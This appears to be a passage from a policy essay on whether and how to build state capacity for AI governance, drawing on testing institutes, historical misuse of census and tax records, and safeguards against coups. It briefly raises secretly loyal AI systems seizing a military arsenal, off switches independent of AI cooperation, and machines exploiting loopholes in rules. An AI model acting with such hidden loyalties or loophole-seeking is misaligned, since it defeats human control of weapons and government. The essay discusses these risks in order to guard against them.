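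Research can be very valuable when it is unclear whether a reform would raise or lower risk. Suppose the donor thinks the reform has a 60% chance of lowering total risk by 1 point and a 40% chance of raising it by 0.6 points. If she goes ahead, she lowers risk by 0.6 − 0.24 = 0.36 points on average. If she could first learn from research which outcome to expect, she would go ahead only if the reform would lower risk, and the average reduction would be 0.6 points. The research would therefore add 0.24 points, two-thirds as much as the reform would achieve without it. Research on state capacity is rarely that conclusive, so its actual value would be lower.

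Chappell (2026), in *Why I favor fallibilism over cluelessness*, objects that people can reasonably answer some very hard questions. He thinks we can reasonably expect a nuclear war to be bad overall, and that anyone whose premises imply otherwise should doubt the premises. A commenter asked why we should trust Richard Chappell's judgement over that of an imagined "Anti-Richard", who judges that a nuclear war might leave humanity more peaceful or make room for aliens with better values. Chappell answered that someone can ask this about any belief, and that people have to decide which claims are more credible.

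Chappell also proposes that acts with good visible effects will probably turn out well in the long run. This would slightly favour strengthening states, since clean water and honest courts are good in themselves. But he means it only as a default, and there are specific reasons to doubt it here. The visible benefits of a tax office are weak evidence about whether its revenue will later pay for autonomous weapons.

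Acting on a best estimate seems right for someone who has to choose today. But that estimate is a much weaker basis for a long campaign to strengthen states in general, because a small change in it could make the campaign look harmful instead of helpful partway through.

### Keeping options open

If estimates are likely to change, it makes sense to avoid choices that are hard to reverse. *A challenge to Premise 1 of the unawareness argument* (2026) makes this idea more precise by comparing committing to an act now with learning more first and then choosing from options that still include it. The better-informed chooser might pick something else, but never something she thought was worse. Learning first is therefore at least as good by her standards, provided that it does not remove any options or have large effects of its own.

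Winter and Bullock propose a similar strategy of building regulatory capacity before writing strict rules. They think both optimists and pessimists about AI should support it. They expect the cost to fall mainly on taxpayers, with almost no burden on companies.

A general increase in state capacity does not meet the two conditions. Officials can use new powers before anyone has finished thinking about them, and rivals may react while the powers are still being built. A president or minister will make the later choice, and may have different aims from the people who argued for building the capacity. Doing nothing also fails the conditions if institutions take years to build, because a government that waits may lose the option of acting in time. The strategy works best for capacity that mainly produces information, such as a laboratory that tests AI models.

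### Strengthening only some functions

Selective capacity building means strengthening the state functions that restrain danger, such as testing, oversight and treaty verification, rather than all functions at once. It may do less good than a general reform would at its best, but its sign may be clearer. Suppose, again with invented figures, that a testing office lowers the risk of losing control by 0.1 to 0.4 points and raises other risks by at most 0.08 points. The total change is then between −0.4 and −0.02, so every estimate favours having the office. Even the permissive rule would tell a donor to prefer it to doing nothing. But if the side effects could reach 0.15 points, the sign would be uncertain again. (DiGiovanni would reply that nobody can put a ceiling on side effects that nobody has thought of.)

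Vaintrob recommends higher salaries and faster hiring for technical staff, and enough money for the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) to test advanced models itself. NIST could practise on older models with the companies' help, and the government could later make tests compulsory where failures would be most serious. She would also separate the officials who buy AI from those who regulate it, so that a supplier has less influence over the rules it must follow.

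NIST's history supports the case for in-house experts. In 2006 it published a method of generating random numbers for encryption that the National Security Agency (NSA), the American electronic spying agency, had promoted. Documents leaked in 2013 indicated that the NSA had put a back door in the method. NIST withdrew it, and outside reviewers advised NIST to hire more cryptographers so that it could judge the NSA's advice and reject it when necessary. With more experts of its own, NIST, a civilian agency, might have restrained a more secretive part of the same government.

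Forethought recommends building technical capacity in the legislature as well as the executive, and sharing information about powerful AI systems with representatives of all major parties. Congress once had its own technical advisers, in the Office of Technology Assessment. In 1984 the office published a paper concluding that a near-perfect shield against nuclear missiles was too unlikely to guide policy. The Pentagon asked it to withdraw the paper, and it refused. Congress kept funding missile defence, though it gave President Reagan less than he asked for. It closed the office in 1995. The office's experts helped legislators question the executive, but they depended on legislators wanting their advice.

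Vaintrob favors helping the State Department adopt AI for negotiating and enforcing treaties. Spies can also use treaty verification, even though it seems clearly aimed at restraint. In the 1990s American intelligence used the UN's weapons inspections in Iraq to eavesdrop on Saddam Hussein's security services. Governments had lent and paid many of those inspectors. The inspectors who arrived in 2002 were UN employees, which probably made the inspections harder to misuse. Verification skills can also go unused. The United States and Russia stopped inspecting each other's nuclear forces in 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed, and the treaty that provided for the inspections expired in February 2026.

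**Independent suppliers.** Forethought wants militaries to buy AI from several independent developers, so that one company's secretly loyal systems could not take over the whole arsenal. Having several weapons makers isn't enough if they all design weapons with the same developer's AI. But competing suppliers also make it easier to replace a company that refuses a request, as the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic showed. This measure therefore protects better against a coup by a company than against one by a president.

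**Command of military AI.** Forethought says no single person should direct enough military AI to stage a coup. A government could divide command among many officers, require several approvals, or let a court veto unlawful orders. Forethought more tentatively suggests that fully autonomous weapons should never fire on a country's own citizens. It would also give these weapons a remote off switch that does not rely on the AI behaving as intended. Inspectors would need to watch civilian factories as well, because a plant that makes ordinary drones might quickly switch to armed ones.

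Someone still has to decide what these rules mean in unexpected cases. If the machines follow the intentions of the people who wrote the rules, those people gain a great deal of power. If the machines defer to a committee, the committee could stage a coup. If they interpret the rules themselves, they might act on an unforeseen loophole. Forethought has no complete solution, but recommends testing the rules on as many strange cases as possible before using the weapons.

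The limits on command are perhaps the most clearly beneficial of these measures. A ban on firing at a country's own citizens would barely weaken its army against foreign enemies, so it would give a rival little advantage and little reason for alarm. Testing is slightly riskier, because the people who find out what a model can do also learn how to use it.

Another of Vaintrob's recommendations is harder to classify. She wants agencies to standardise their data and keep it in compatible systems, which would help them adopt AI. She would also add controls on which data the AI can access. But incompatible systems make it hard for a ruler to assemble a file on every critic, and it would be easier for a ruler to remove access controls than to join those systems together.

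### Civilian tools turned to coercion

Governments have often used records for purposes their collectors did not intend. Before the Second World War, the Netherlands had one of Europe's most thorough population registers, which helped officials run public services. After Germany invaded in 1940, the occupiers used the registers to find Jews. About three-quarters of the country's Jews were murdered, compared with about a quarter in France. Historians point to other causes too, such as the type of occupation government and the lack of places to hide, so the registers explain only part of the difference. In 1943 resistance fighters attacked the Amsterdam registry with explosives, but most of the records survived.

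A democracy can misuse its own records even when no one has invaded it. In 1942 the US Census Bureau gave the army block-by-block counts of Japanese Americans on the West Coast, which helped the army round them up for internment. Congress suspended the confidentiality of census records that year. The historian Margo Anderson and the statistician William Seltzer later found that in 1943 the bureau had also given the Secret Service the names and addresses of Japanese Americans in the Washington area.

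Congress restored the confidentiality rules after the war, and they have held up fairly well. In 1980 FBI agents arrived at a census office in Colorado Springs with a search warrant, but they left without the confidential forms. The bureau had legal protection and staff willing to insist on it. Congress was also not under wartime pressure to change the law, so this was an easier test than the one in 1942.

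Tax records have a more mixed history. In 1972 President Nixon's lawyer gave the head of the Internal Revenue Service, Johnnie Walters, a list of political opponents to investigate. Walters consulted the Treasury secretary, George Shultz, and locked the list in a safe instead of acting on it. In 1976, after Nixon had resigned, Congress made this kind of refusal a general rule by passing a strict law on the confidentiality of tax returns.

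In April 2025, however, the tax service agreed to help immigration officers find people they wanted to deport. The officers asked about roughly 1.28 million people, and the service gave them addresses for about 47,000. In November a federal judge found that the service had broken the law and ordered it to stop sharing addresses, but immigration officers already knew the ones it had sent. Litigation over the agreement continued into 2026.

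Singapore went through a similar change much faster. In 2020 it introduced TraceTogether, a system that recorded who had been near whom, and promised to use the data only to trace COVID infections. More than 70% of residents had joined by January 2021, when a minister told parliament that the police could also obtain the data for criminal investigations. After public criticism, parliament limited this to seven kinds of serious crime. Germany's contact-tracing app kept the records on people's phones, so even without a promise from the government, the police had no central list of contacts to request.

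These cases were chosen because something notable happened, so they can't show how often governments misuse civilian tools, but they suggest that a tool's design matters as much as its original purpose. A testing office that keeps no records on citizens would be much harder to turn against them than a database that links their records, whatever laws governed each.

### Whether selection lasts

People and skills move between agencies even when data does not. Suppose a government trains 100 people to test AI, and 30 of them later take jobs in weapons programmes. The government has gained 70 testers and up to 30 weapons engineers. The harm depends on whether the weapons programmes would have found other engineers anyway. A small country might have nobody else, while the Pentagon could probably recruit from industry. Hanson and Sigman also find that different kinds of state capacity tend to rise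 together, which suggests that gains in one office may spread to others.

A later government can keep an office but change its purpose. The Biden administration set up the US AI Safety Institute within NIST in 2023. In June 2025 the Trump administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation and gave it tasks that included assessing foreign AI systems and opposing burdensome foreign regulation of American technology. The center still had people who could test models, but it served American competitiveness more openly than before.

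Leaders can also remove safeguards. Forethought accepts this, but gives several reasons why safeguards may still help. Removing some of them requires the cooperation of other powerful people. Many would-be usurpers may be opportunists who would seize power if it were easy but would not spend years dismantling safeguards. And since nobody knows who will be in a position to stage a coup, even powerful people have a reason to want protection from each other. This last reason is strongest before anyone has a clear lead, which favors setting up safeguards early.

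A recent court ruling provides some evidence that such limits can hold. In December 2025 the US Supreme Court refused to let President Trump deploy the National Guard in the Chicago area over the governor's objections, and he soon announced that the troops would leave. But the limit held partly because Trump complied and the troops were people who could have questioned an order to stay. An automated force would need the limit built into its chain of command.

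Vaintrob worries more about safeguards that agencies drop because they are too much trouble, particularly in a crisis. She recommends a few important safeguards that are easy to follow, keep working as AI improves and can survive an emergency. A short list of forbidden uses, with a response agreed in advance for each violation, would meet these criteria better than a long approval process. A leader who wants to move quickly can bypass a long process, as Hegseth's board for waiving requirements at the Pentagon shows.

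A rival government may see even a careful measure as a threat. If the United States hires hundreds of experts to test whether AI can break into computers, Chinese officials can't be sure that the experts will only run tests. Vaintrob suggests putting less emphasis on military uses of AI and promoting uses that benefit several countries. The government could also publish some of its testing methods and invite foreign experts to watch. That would be easier for tests of whether a model obeys its operators than for tests of whether it can design a weapon, since publishing methods for the weapon tests might help terrorists.

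Some of the capacity could be built outside the state that might misuse it. Vaintrob recommends supporting independent auditors and AI institutions in countries such as Britain and the Netherlands, mainly in case the US government becomes ineffective. These bodies would also be useful if that government became effective and dangerous, because a president could not simply change their mission. But they could not force an American company to open its data centres, so they would depend on its cooperation or on a government willing to compel it.
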